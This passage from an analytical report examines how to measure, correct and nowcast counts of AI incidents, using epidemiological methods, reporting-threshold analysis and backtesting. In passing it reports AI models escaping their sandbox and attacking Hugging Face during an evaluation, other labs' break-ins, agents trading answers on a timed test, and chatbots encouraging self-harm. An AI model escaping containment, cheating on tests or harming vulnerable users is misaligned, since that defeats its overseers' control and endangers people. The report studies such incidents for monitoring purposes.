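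For deepfakes, the paper reports a variance more than 12 times the mean, which would imply an *n* of about 0.7. At least part of that variance comes from a rising average, though. The average rose from roughly 0.25 incidents a month to 6.5 after March 2022, and that step alone would produce a ratio of about 4 with no copying. Further growth within the later period must account for some of the rest. The reported figure may also come from counts by report date, because the same passage applies it to vehicles, for which the ratio was only 1.2 when the researchers counted by incident date.

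So the deepfake data do not show whether perpetrators copied one another. A researcher would learn more from reading the 296 deepfake records for signs of imitation.

### When one report causes another

Reports spread much more readily than incidents do. The 75 vehicle incidents in the study had 565 news reports, an average of about 7.5 each. Journalists follow up on each other's stories, and readers share them. Sornette cites research that found some retweet cascades had a branching ratio above 1 in their first minutes to hours. A reproduction number for news stories could therefore be meaningful, but it would measure attention rather than harm.

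A report can also lead people to discover older incidents. Matias and Zhang write that after the attack on Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The first disclosure may well have prompted the search, but it cannot have caused incidents that had already happened.

Suppose one company reports an incident in June. Five others then search their logs, and in July each reports one incident from the previous winter. If an analyst uses publication dates and assumes a one-month interval between an incident and those it causes, the series has an *R* of 5. But the occurrence dates show that the five incidents happened before the one that supposedly caused them. An analyst testing for spread therefore has to use occurrence dates, although attention can still affect which incidents people find.

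Sometimes a report causes another report without any new incident, as when the AIID's roundup on deepfake fraud led to a story in the Guardian. A report can also lead to a new incident. Other criminals may learn a method from a news story about a successful scam, in which case the first scam helped cause the later ones, through the report. To establish that, an investigator would need evidence of where the later criminals got the idea.

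### What evidence would justify a reproduction number?

The most direct evidence is a record of which incident caused which. In 2015 one traveller brought the respiratory disease MERS to South Korea, and Sornette analysed data on 134 people who fell ill afterwards. Contact tracers had identified who infected 98 of them (73%). Earlier research had found that about 12.6 days usually passed between the start of a patient's symptoms and the start of symptoms in someone they infected. Sornette used that figure to estimate that people who fell ill between 17 and 27 May infected 3.9 others on average, and that later patients infected almost nobody.

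For AI incidents, the equivalent would be a court record in which a fraudster admits copying an earlier scam, or logs that show one agent's output entering another. With enough of these linked pairs, the analyst could also estimate the generation interval instead of assuming it.

To find out whether one AI incident led to another, investigators must exclude pairs that merely share a source. *Hantavirus Pulmonary Syndrome in Argentina, 1995–2008* describes how health investigators did this for a virus that people usually catch from rodents. They suspected transmission between two patients if the patients had been in close contact, had little other exposure, and fell ill 16 to 35 days apart. They did not count patients exposed to the same permanent source. By that standard, two frauds committed with a kit from the same seller would not count as spread.

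Investigators may be able to estimate *R*, the average number of further incidents each incident directly causes, by identifying which incidents had outside causes, without tracing every link. *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* estimates *R* for a virus from the share of patients who caught it directly from animals. When *R* is below 1, each infection from an animal leads on average to a chain of 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, or 1/(1 − *R*), human cases. Only the first comes from the animal, so the share from animals is 1 − *R*. If investigators established that outside causes accounted for 90 of 100 AI incidents and earlier incidents for the other 10, *R* would be about 0.1. Incidents of unknown origin would have to be left out, because a missing explanation is not evidence that an earlier incident was the cause.

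Another approach is to watch what happens when a common source disappears. In 2013 people in China caught the bird flu virus H7N9 at live poultry markets, and a few may have caught it from each other. Shanghai closed its markets on 6 April, and the last of its 33 patients fell ill a week later. *Distinguishing Between Reservoir Exposure and Human-to-Human Transmission for Emerging Pathogens* (Kucharski, Mills and colleagues, 2014) combined a renewal equation with a changing risk from the markets. In simulations, this method could recover the true *R* given the usual time between linked cases and the approximate date of the closure. Without any information about the markets, the estimates were widely scattered and apparently biased.

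Across three outbreaks, Kucharski and colleagues estimated that 13% of cases came from other people, with a range from 1% to 32%. Their estimates of *R* still depended on the generation interval. For Zhejiang province, the estimate was 0.03 with an interval of 9.6 days and 0.26 with an interval of three days.

A fix to a hosted model could serve the same purpose as a market closure if the developer published the date of the fix. Incidents that depended directly on the flaw should stop, and an analyst could look for later ones that imitate them. But people may move to another model with the same flaw, which would keep the incidents going without any copying, so the analyst would need to know which model each incident involved.

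The number of incidents limits what any of these methods can show. For his test of whether *n* exceeds 1, Sornette gives the number of events needed for an even chance of success as roughly

5.1 · *n* / (*n* − 1)²

These events must be old enough for most of what they triggered to have appeared in the data. An *n* of 1.34 requires about 60 such events, but 1.05 requires more than 2,000. The AIID had recorded only about 1,800 incidents in total by mid-November 2026, too few to reliably detect a weak, self-sustaining spread even if they all belonged to one episode.

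An AI worm outside the laboratory might be the first case to meet these conditions. Analysts could use logs to trace which computer infected which, and when, and a large outbreak would supply thousands of events. They would then calculate *R* from infected computers, so the result would not depend on how many incidents the editors chose to record.

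## Can a change in harm be told from a change in use, attention or reporting rules?

The number of recorded incidents can rise even if no incident causes another. AI systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more, or journalists and companies may be reporting a larger share of the harm. Correcting for late reports cannot show which of these happened.

### Four factors in one count

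For any period and type of incident,

expected recorded count = *E* · *h* · *a* · *q*

Here *E* is exposure, *h* is the average number of incidents per unit of exposure, *a* is ascertainment (the share of incidents that are ever recorded) and *q* is completeness (the share of those that have been recorded so far). Mengesha and colleagues use three factors, namely exposure, harm per unit of exposure, and the propensity to observe and report that harm. This report splits the third factor into *a* and *q* because a nowcast can correct for incidents that are recorded late but not for those that are never recorded.

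In this invented example, recorded incidents double while harm per use falls.

| | June last year | June this year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (*E*) | 100 million | 250 million | × 2.5 |
| Incidents per million conversations (*h*) | 2 | 1.6 | × 0.8 |
| Incidents that happened | 200 | 400 | × 2 |
| Ascertainment (*a*) | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Completeness (*q*) | 100% | 50% | × 0.5 |
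| In the database now | 20 | 40 | × 2 |
| After a perfect delay correction | 20 | 80 | × 4 |

The nowcast correctly predicts that this June's count will reach 80, which is four times last June's count, but the number of incidents only doubled. The uncorrected count shows the right growth only because the missing reports happen to offset the wider coverage.

Dividing the corrected counts by exposure does not solve the problem either. It gives 0.2 recorded incidents per million conversations last June and 0.32 this June, a rise of 60%, even though the true rate fell by 20%.

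An analyst who knows exposure and completeness can still estimate only the product *h* · *a*. The counts would be the same if harm per conversation had risen by 60% and coverage had not changed. Separating harm from coverage requires evidence other than the counts.

### Why the recorded share changes

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record of it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The share of incidents that ends up in the database is the product of the shares that pass each step. If 80% pass each of the six steps, 26% end up in the database. If 90% pass each step, 53% do, so a modest improvement at every step can double the count.

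Public attention affects several of these steps. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares an index of AI incidents with AI use, describes two opposing biases in the AIID. When AI attracts more attention, which tends to happen while use is growing, people report more incidents. As AI becomes routine, though, each incident may attract less coverage. Counts that AI companies publish depend on how much each company invests in detecting misuse.

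Searching for incidents also raises the count, as the AIID's work in the Kosovo press did. In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then searched for more sites where agents had gathered and kept finding them, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Their search would have raised the number of known sites that month even if agents had stopped using them.

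*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children and notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report. If the harm from AI shifted from sudden accidents to slow harms like these, the number of reported incidents could fall while the harm grew.

Adding a category to a reporting system can make an existing problem look new. The FBI's internet crime centre included a section on AI for the first time in its report for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues report that about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioned AI that year, but they give no comparable figure for 2024. Total complaints of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but these totals don't show how much of the increase involved AI.

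### What the reporting rules count

A law's reporting rules can exclude even a famous incident from an official count. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face.

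About 700 agents took part in that attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law also did not cover the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed.

If California's first yearly summary shows no incidents, that could mean either that none happened or that companies are not complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that each report must give the date of occurrence, so the state could correct for delay. That would not help, because incidents below the threshold are never reported.

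The threshold for reporting may also change. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would make the record more useful, but the new counts would not be comparable with the old ones. If a state receives 5 reports a year under the old rule and the new rule adds 45 near misses, the official count rises tenfold with no change in harm. The state could keep a comparable count by continuing to publish the number of reports that meet the old definition.

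When no law requires reporting, the record depends on who chooses to report. In July 2026, KQED could name only two frontier model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and it noted that the others' silence did not mean they had had none.

Company filings have another threshold: companies listed in the United States must tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, which leaves out most accidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies, then searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

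| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Chincholikar and Chawla checked for missed disclosures by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the last two groups, and found none. The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to involve large losses or formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported an impact of about $478 million from Cruise.

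These results show how strongly a count can depend on a threshold. If regulators made companies name all of these incidents, the number in filings would rise from 4 to 307, or about 77-fold. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that the results do not show that any company broke the rules.

The true share of AI incidents that companies disclose is probably lower than 1.3%, because the study began with incidents that were already public. It also left out 243 incidents that involved only private companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a similar study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. If OpenAI listed its shares, a count based on filings could rise for that reason alone.

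### Adjusting for miles, software and searches

Exposure is easiest to measure for driverless cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the 23.4 million miles that companies reported driving autonomously in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The AIID lists 39 vehicle incidents from those years, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 each month. The researchers take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater danger.

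The conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value is 0.274, so if there were no real trend, chance would still produce one at least this strong more than a quarter of the time. The implied 95% range for the monthly change is about −0.065 to +0.02, which over four years could mean anything from a steep fall to a substantial rise. The incidents also come from several places, while the miles come only from California.

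The researchers did not adjust the vehicle series for press attention because they reasoned that spikes in coverage are short and do not systematically bias reporting. Cruise's suspension is a counterexample, since the AIID series rose for the next six months while the company's collisions almost stopped.

Mengesha and colleagues get a clearer result from crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4.

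The weak point is the 2025 mileage, which the researchers estimated by scaling up Waymo's own figures. Waymo accounted for 49% of the industry's miles by one measure and 68% of its crash reports, and they used the average. Using 49% would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and using 68% would give about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the fall does not depend on which share is used.

For deepfakes, nobody has a figure like miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the popularity of eight open-source tools, measured by the stars that users give them on GitHub. Older stars count for less, losing half their weight every 24 months. The model is

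log(expected incidents) = constant + time trend + *b* · search interest + log(software popularity)

The model assumes that expected incidents double when software popularity doubles. It doesn't estimate this relationship, so there is no coefficient or significance test to report. GitHub stars also don't cover commercial deepfake services, which may have grown at a different pace.

The data do provide an estimate for attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake". In the model, a one standard deviation increase in searches, about 24 points on a 100-point scale, was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents. The 95% range is about 0.85 to 4.2 (p = 0.121), so the data are consistent with both no effect of attention and a fourfold increase in incidents.

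A precise estimate would still be hard to interpret, because incidents also cause searches. For example, the deepfakes of Taylor Swift in January 2024 drew worldwide attention. If a model attributes extra reports to the resulting searches, it can remove part of a real increase in harm from its estimate.

The adjusted series, which the researchers define as the gap between the actual and predicted number of incidents, also has a problem. The prediction includes the time trend, so if harm per use rises steadily, the prediction rises with it and most of the increase is missing from the series. The series can show sudden departures from the trend, but it does not reliably show whether deepfake tools have gradually become more harmful.

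### Comparing two periods

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler framework that compares only two periods. It starts with a precise question in a fixed format, which they call SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe:

Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period with the best evidence available. There are four tiers:

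1. Take the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Combine partial sources into an estimate, with incident databases as a minimum for harm.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The result depends on whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are going up or down:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
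|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

"Mitigating" does not mean that total harm is falling. If exposure triples and harm per use halves, total harm rises by half.

To allow for uncertainty, the analyst gives every estimate a factor *u*, such that the true value has a 95% chance of being between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate times *u*. A computer draws many possible values and counts how often each trajectory appears. The method then moves weight to a fifth category, "unclassifiable", when the direction of either trend is uncertain.

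The main case study concerns US users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It asks in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No source counts them, so Mengesha and colleagues combined several:

- OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all chatbots in both years.
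- They estimated that weekly US users of chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
- From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
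| Conversations with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesirable response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose but harm per conversation fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating". With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the weights are 59% for "mitigating", 10% for "escalating" and 32% for "unclassifiable". The probability that harm per conversation fell is about 82% before the method moves weight to "unclassifiable".

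These weights are based on the assumption that errors in harm and exposure are independent. They aren't, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses. If they overestimated the number of users by 50%, both figures would be 50% too high and their ratio would stay the same. The fall in harm per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models, which may not represent other companies' chatbots.

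The incident records do not clearly confirm the fall. The AIID had two individual cases that matched the question in 2024 and six in 2025, a threefold rise, the same as the rise in exposure. If these counts are taken at face value, harm per conversation did not change. But the counts are tiny, and the cases involve suicide, self-harm or suicidal ideation, while the estimate in the table counts any undesirable response.

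A few records can also distort a count. In the search of the AIID, a language model put the total harm in 2025 at between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, but almost all of these came from two records that summarised a general problem instead of describing one event.

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, or deepfake investment scams. For scams, the relevant exposure is the number of attempts, but most people who ignore a fake video never tell anyone. Declining to classify seems right here, since any figure for exposure would be a guess.

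### Can overlapping databases reveal what both miss?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. They later catch a second batch and see how many have marks. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, with two lists of patients. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

*N̂* = *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m*

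Suppose 1,000 AI incidents happen. One database records 300 of them and another records 200, independently of each other. The second should contain about 20% of the first one's incidents, so they share about 60. The estimated total is 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000, which is correct and includes the 560 incidents that neither database recorded.

This method fails if both databases depend on the news. Suppose the press covers 400 of the 1,000 incidents, and the other 600 cannot enter either database. The first still records 300 and the second 200, but all of them come from the same 400. They share about 150, so the estimate is 300 × 200 / 150 = 400, which is the number of incidents the press covered. Adding a third database that relies on the same newspapers would not reveal the other 600.

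AI incident databases are much closer to the second case. Mengesha and colleagues write that the AIID and the OECD's monitor probably share many of their sources. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* combines these two with a third repository, AIAAIC, and notes that all three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting.

Other differences push the estimate up. AIAAIC accepts "controversies" as well as incidents, while the AIID requires harm or near harm. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives totals for May 2024 of 905 for AIAAIC and 657 for the AIID, but not the overlap, which the estimate depends on. If AIAAIC had every AIID incident, the estimated total would be 905. If it had only half of them, the estimate would be about 1,810, even if the other half were missing only because of editorial rules. Analysts also overestimate the total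 when they fail to notice that two records describe the same event. In the example with shared news sources, an analyst who overlooked 50 of the 150 matches would estimate 600 incidents instead of 400.

Capture-recapture needs at least one list that does not depend on press coverage, such as a company's internal logs or mandatory reports. Securities filings are less suitable, because the lawsuits that make companies disclose an incident also attract journalists. Chincholikar and Chawla's data could not be used this way in any case, because they looked only for incidents already in the AIID.

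Surveys of victims can also help estimate how many incidents go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 4.8% of US victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, before deepfake scams were common, so they cannot show whether that share has changed since.

### When a trend survives the bias

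Mengesha and colleagues argue that a comparison between two periods can be more reliable than the figures for either one, because stable biases cancel, as constant ascertainment does in the reproduction number. After correction for delay and exposure,

change in recorded rate = change in *h* × change in *a*

The trend is right if *a* stays the same. This is a good reason to compare figures from the same database, using the same definition, over a period short enough that reporting habits have not changed. Mengesha and colleagues add the condition that the way of measuring must stay fixed.

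That condition is stricter than it sounds. Ascertainment can be constant for every type of incident and still change overall. Suppose that a database records half of all vehicle incidents and 5% of chatbot incidents:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Chatbot incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Total incidents | 200 | 280 |
| Recorded | 50 + 5 = 55 | 40 + 10 = 50 |

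Incidents rose by 40% while the recorded count fell by 9%. An analyst can avoid this by comparing each type separately, if there are enough records.

The periods being compared also have to be equally complete. The software that Mengesha and colleagues use to search the databases leaves out the three months before the date of the analysis. That may be enough for yearly comparisons, but it is too short for quarterly ones. Chain-ladder estimates suggest that the AIID's data are about 75% complete for a quarter that ended three months ago and 87% complete for the quarter before, so a steady rate would appear to fall by 14%.

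A trend is also more trustworthy when ascertainment is already high. If a record includes 80% of incidents, ascertainment can rise by at most a quarter, so a doubling of the corrected count means incidents rose by at least 60%. If the record includes only 5%, higher ascertainment alone could multiply the count by up to 20.

Ascertainment can also fall, and no similar limit applies. Crashes per mile fell by about 42% in the federal reports. For the true rate to have stayed the same, companies would have had to stop reporting roughly two in five of the crashes they used to report, despite a legal duty to report them. That is possible but unlikely. A fall of the same size in press coverage would be much less surprising, since editors have no duty to cover a type of accident and can lose interest in it.

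## How would a sound nowcast of AI incidents be built and tested?

The closest parallel to the AIID is the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), which gathers reports of battles, riots and protests from the news and other sources. Its staff code the events by hand and update the database every week. As with AI incidents, some events enter the database within days and others years later.

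### Reporting delays in conflict data

Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded the ACLED database every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025. They compared each copy with earlier ones to find newly added events, and analysed 52,793 of them from Africa. They needed repeated downloads because ACLED's timestamp changes whenever somebody edits a record.

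More than half of the events entered the database within two weeks, but the latest counts were still very low. On 30 June the database held 445 events for the week that began on 17 June, and by late December it held 870 for that week.

About 84% of the new entries were less than 20 weeks old, and about 90% were less than 100 weeks old. Most of the older ones came from sources that handed over past cases in bulk. On 28 January 2025, for example, ACLED added 3,901 events from South Sudan, all from one source and all more than 40 weeks old. Razakason and colleagues removed the largest of these batches and studied delays of up to 20 weeks.

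They estimated the probability that an event enters in a given week if it has not already entered, allowing for the type of event and conditions in the country. Compared with events in closed autocracies, events in democracies entered at a rate about 19% higher, and events in autocracies that hold elections entered at a rate about 19% lower. Events also entered faster where conflicts had killed more people and where governments censored the media less. National income made little difference.

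In contrast to the other results, events entered the data faster in countries where journalists censor themselves more. Razakason and colleagues suggest that such media may suppress some events entirely instead of reporting them late. Short delays can therefore coincide with low ascertainment, as could happen if an AI company disclosed a few incidents quickly and never reported the rest.

The type of event also affected the delay, but the effect depended on what else the analysis included. Battles were recorded quickly in the raw data, but were among the slowest events to be recorded after adjustment for country conditions. Similarly, the AIID's chatbot cases may be late because many come out through lawsuits, rather than because of the type of harm.

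Delays also differed between countries. In Sudan most entries came in the first five weeks, while in Cameroon the weekly probability of entry peaked around week 13. A single delay curve would correct Sudan's recent counts too much and Cameroon's too little.

Razakason and colleagues describe the delays but do not produce a nowcast. An analyst of AI incidents also has far less data. At its recent pace, the AIID would gain about 540 records in 11 months, which is too few to estimate so many effects. The model therefore has to be simpler, with delays that depend mainly on the source and the type of incident.

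### Preparing the records

In his slides for a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, AIID founder Sean McGregor concludes that nowcasting is possible "but also super hard" and advises people to be specific about incident types (*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor 2026). A narrow class, such as crashes in which a driverless car injures someone, makes it easier to find a measure of exposure and reduces the risk of mistaking a change in the mix of incidents for a change in the rate.

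The analyst then needs to prepare the data:

1. Save a copy of the database every week.
2. Record the occurrence, publication and entry dates of each incident, and measure the delay from occurrence to entry. The publication date shows how much of that delay came before the first report.
3. Note the source of the first report, such as the press, a court filing or a company.
4. Mark incidents that editors found through a deliberate search for old cases.
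5. Choose a maximum delay, such as 12 months. The nowcast then estimates how many of a month's incidents will enter by the ordinary route within 12 months.

### The model

Let *n*(*t*, *g*, *d*) be the number of incidents from month *t* that enter *d* months later. The group *g* combines a source with an incident type, for example press reports of voice-cloning scams. The expected number is

*m*(*t*, *g*, *d*) = *λ*(*t*, *g*) · *p*(*t*, *g*, *d*)

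where *λ* is the expected final count and *p* is the share that enters after *d* months. The final count follows

ln *λ*(*t*, *g*) = ln *E*(*t*) + *α*(*t*) + *γ*(*g*)

Here *E* is exposure, *γ* allows some groups to be larger than others, and *α* is the logarithm of the incident rate per unit of exposure, apart from those differences. Exposure enters as an offset, so doubling it doubles the expected count. If nobody publishes exposure for the latest month, the analyst can set *E* to 1 and estimate incidents per month instead, because guessing the exposure would add error to the rate.

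The rate usually changes slowly but can jump:

*α*(*t*) = *α*(*t* − 1) + *ε*(*t*)

Each month's step *ε* is drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is usually a small value *σ* but, with probability *π*, is a large value *τ*. With *σ* = 0.1, *τ* = 0.7 and *π* = 2%, the rate typically changes by about 10% a month, and about once in 50 months it can easily double or halve. If the standard deviation were always *σ*, a doubling would be a step of seven standard deviations, and the model would smooth most of it away. The equation has no transmission term, so past incidents do not cause new ones in the model.

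For delays, the analyst can use the same form as Razakason and colleagues. The probability that an incident enters after exactly *d* months, if it has not entered sooner, is

*h*(*t*, *g*, *d*) = 1 − exp(−exp(*β*(*d*) + *δ*(*g*) + *κ*(*t* + *d*)))

The probability that a waiting incident enters in a given month, *h*, depends on the incident's age (*β*), its group (*δ*) and the editors' pace in that calendar month (*κ*). If editors normally enter 40% of waiting incidents in a month and then double their pace, *κ* rises by ln 2 and *h* becomes 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The share of incidents that enter after *d* months is *h* for that month multiplied by the probability of not having entered earlier. At the maximum delay, *h* equals 1 because the target includes only incidents that have entered by then.

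Wilsens and colleagues show how to fit such a model when final counts follow a Poisson distribution and each incident's delay is independent. The count in every cell of the reporting triangle then follows a Poisson distribution too, and the log-likelihood is

Σ [*n* · ln *m* − *m* − ln *n*!]

The sum includes only cells whose reporting dates have passed, so reports still to come do not count as zeros. AI incidents tend to come in bunches, so a negative binomial distribution, with variance *m* + *m*²/*φ*, is probably a better choice. A smaller *φ* allows more bunching. The analyst then simulates the remaining cells many times and adds each simulated total to the number of reports received so far, which gives a range for the final count.

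Incidents found through deliberate searches go into a separate tally, not the triangle. Otherwise a search like the AIID's in Kosovo could look like a wave of incidents. Leaving these records out also causes an error, since editors would have found some of them anyway, but a smaller one. If editors start reading the same newspapers every month, the search becomes an ordinary source and can have its own group.

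When a company searches its old logs, the analyst should also record the date of the search and the period it covered, so that months nobody has searched do not appear to be free of incidents.

### Testing the nowcast on the past

To backtest the model, the analyst takes a saved copy of the database from a past date, fits the model to that copy alone and predicts the count that each recent month will reach after 12 months. The analyst compares these predictions with the counts the database later showed, and repeats the test for many dates. Exposure figures and model settings must also come from the time of the copy. Sorting today's database by entry date is a poor substitute for a saved copy, because it hides records that editors have since merged, removed or redated.

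A complicated model is worthwhile only if it does better than simple ones. The AIID roundups allow a very small comparison, using the same three predictions as the earlier chain-ladder check. Each cell gives the number of incidents by which a method missed the count three months later:

| Method | Nov–Jan, predicted on 31 January | Nov–Jan, predicted on 30 April | Feb–Apr, predicted on 30 April | Average |
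|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28 | 17 | 28 | 24 |
| Same as the previous quarter at that age | 25 | 33 | 17 | 25 |
| Chain ladder | 6 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

The chain ladder reduced the average error by about 70%, so it is the baseline that a new method should beat. But three overlapping tests are far too few to rank methods reliably.

The ranges need testing as well. A method's 95% ranges should contain the final count in about 95% of tests. Checking this takes many tests, because a method whose ranges contain the count only 80% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of containing it in at least 18 of 20 independent tests. Monthly backtests are not even independent, because the same incidents appear in several of them.

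Forecasters can also achieve good coverage with ranges too wide to be useful. Analysts therefore use a proper score, which gives forecasters the best average result when they state the probabilities they believe. Suppose there is a 70% chance that incidents rose, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if incidents rose, 0 if they didn't). A forecaster who states 70% has an average penalty of 0.42, while one who states 100% has an average penalty of 0.3. This penalty rewards exaggeration, so it is not a proper score.

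The logarithmic score instead uses the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The honest forecast of 70% then has an average penalty of 0.61, a forecast of 90% has 0.76, and a claim of certainty has an infinite one. For counts, the ranked probability score is often more practical:

score = Σ (*F*(*k*) − **1**[*y* ≤ *k*])²

The sum runs over all possible counts *k*. *F*(*k*) is the predicted probability that the final count is *k* or lower, and the bracket is 1 if the actual count *y* is *k* or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the final count is 10, a nowcast that gave 12 with certainty scores 2, while one that gave a 25% chance of 8, a 50% chance of 10 and a 25% chance of 12 scores 0.25. When a nowcast is a single number, the score equals its absolute error, so analysts can compare a full nowcast with the simple baselines.

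Past data may contain no real jump in the incident rate, so the analyst can add one by doubling the incidents in an old copy of the data from a chosen month onward, with realistic reporting delays. The analyst then checks how soon the nowcast shows the increase. The analyst can also move a backlog of reports into one month without adding any incidents, which should change a good nowcast little.

### When to withhold an estimate

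Sometimes the latest reports contain too little information for a useful estimate. Let *λ* be the expected number of incidents in a period and *q* its completeness, so that the expected number of reports so far is *m* = *λq*. If the variance of the reports is *c* times their mean, chance contributes *cm*/*m*², or *c*/*m*, to the squared relative error. If completeness has a standard error of *e*, dividing by it adds about (*e*/*q*)². Together,

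(relative error)² ≈ *c*/*m* + (*e*/*q*)²

An analyst who accepts a relative error of at most *r* should therefore publish only if

*m* ≥ *c* / (*r*² − (*e*/*q*)²)

and *q* is greater than *e*/*r*. Below that level of completeness, no number of reports is enough.

The next table uses a limit of 25%, which gives a 95% range from about half to one and a half times the estimate. It assumes that completeness has a standard error of five percentage points.

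| Completeness | Reports needed so far | Incidents this implies | Reports needed if incidents come in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| 70% | 18 | 25 | 35 |
| 40% | 22 | 54 | 43 |
| 30% | 29 | 96 | 58 |
| 25% | 45 | 178 | 89 |
| 20% or less | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

The analyst should apply the rule to the number of reports expected in advance, for example from the previous period's rate, not the number that arrived. Otherwise, the analyst will publish estimates mainly when the number of reports happens to be high. If the expected number is 16 and the analyst publishes only when at least 16 arrive, the published estimates will be about 19% too high on average.

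The rule also depends on editors working at their usual pace. If they have just added far more or far fewer reports about older months than the model predicted, the analyst should withhold the latest estimate until the reason is clear.

If recorded counts are close to expected counts, none of the six AIID categories listed earlier would pass for May to July 2026, because the largest had only 12 records from that quarter. Even at their peak, deepfakes averaged about 13 a month, so for that category to pass, an analyst would have to combine two months of records and wait until they were about 70% complete.

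All AIID incidents together come closer to passing. The quarter had 56 records and was about 51% complete. It passes if the standard error of completeness is five percentage points and the variance is less than three times the mean. If the standard error is ten points, the variance can be at most about 1.35 times the mean. The narrow classes that suit the model best are therefore usually too small for a monthly estimate from news reports.

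A model that smooths across months may give a narrower range than this rule suggests, because it also uses data from earlier months. But its estimate for the latest month then mostly reflects the earlier months. When an analyst withholds an estimate, the recorded count is still worth publishing as a minimum, along with the estimate for the latest period that passed the rule.

### Records that would supply the data

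An incident database would need only a few additional fields to support this model:

- How precisely the editors know the occurrence date (to the day, month or year).
- The dates of detection, first publication and entry, which later edits should never overwrite.
- How the editors or the company found the incident.
- A history of merges, removals and changes of date.

The AIID already offers a download of the complete database, so researchers can start saving weekly copies now.

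Company logs could provide dates that news reports lack. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents, which the US administration calls "super intelligence". The practices include keeping evidence, opening a channel for reports from outsiders, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a report afterwards. Such records could date most incidents precisely.

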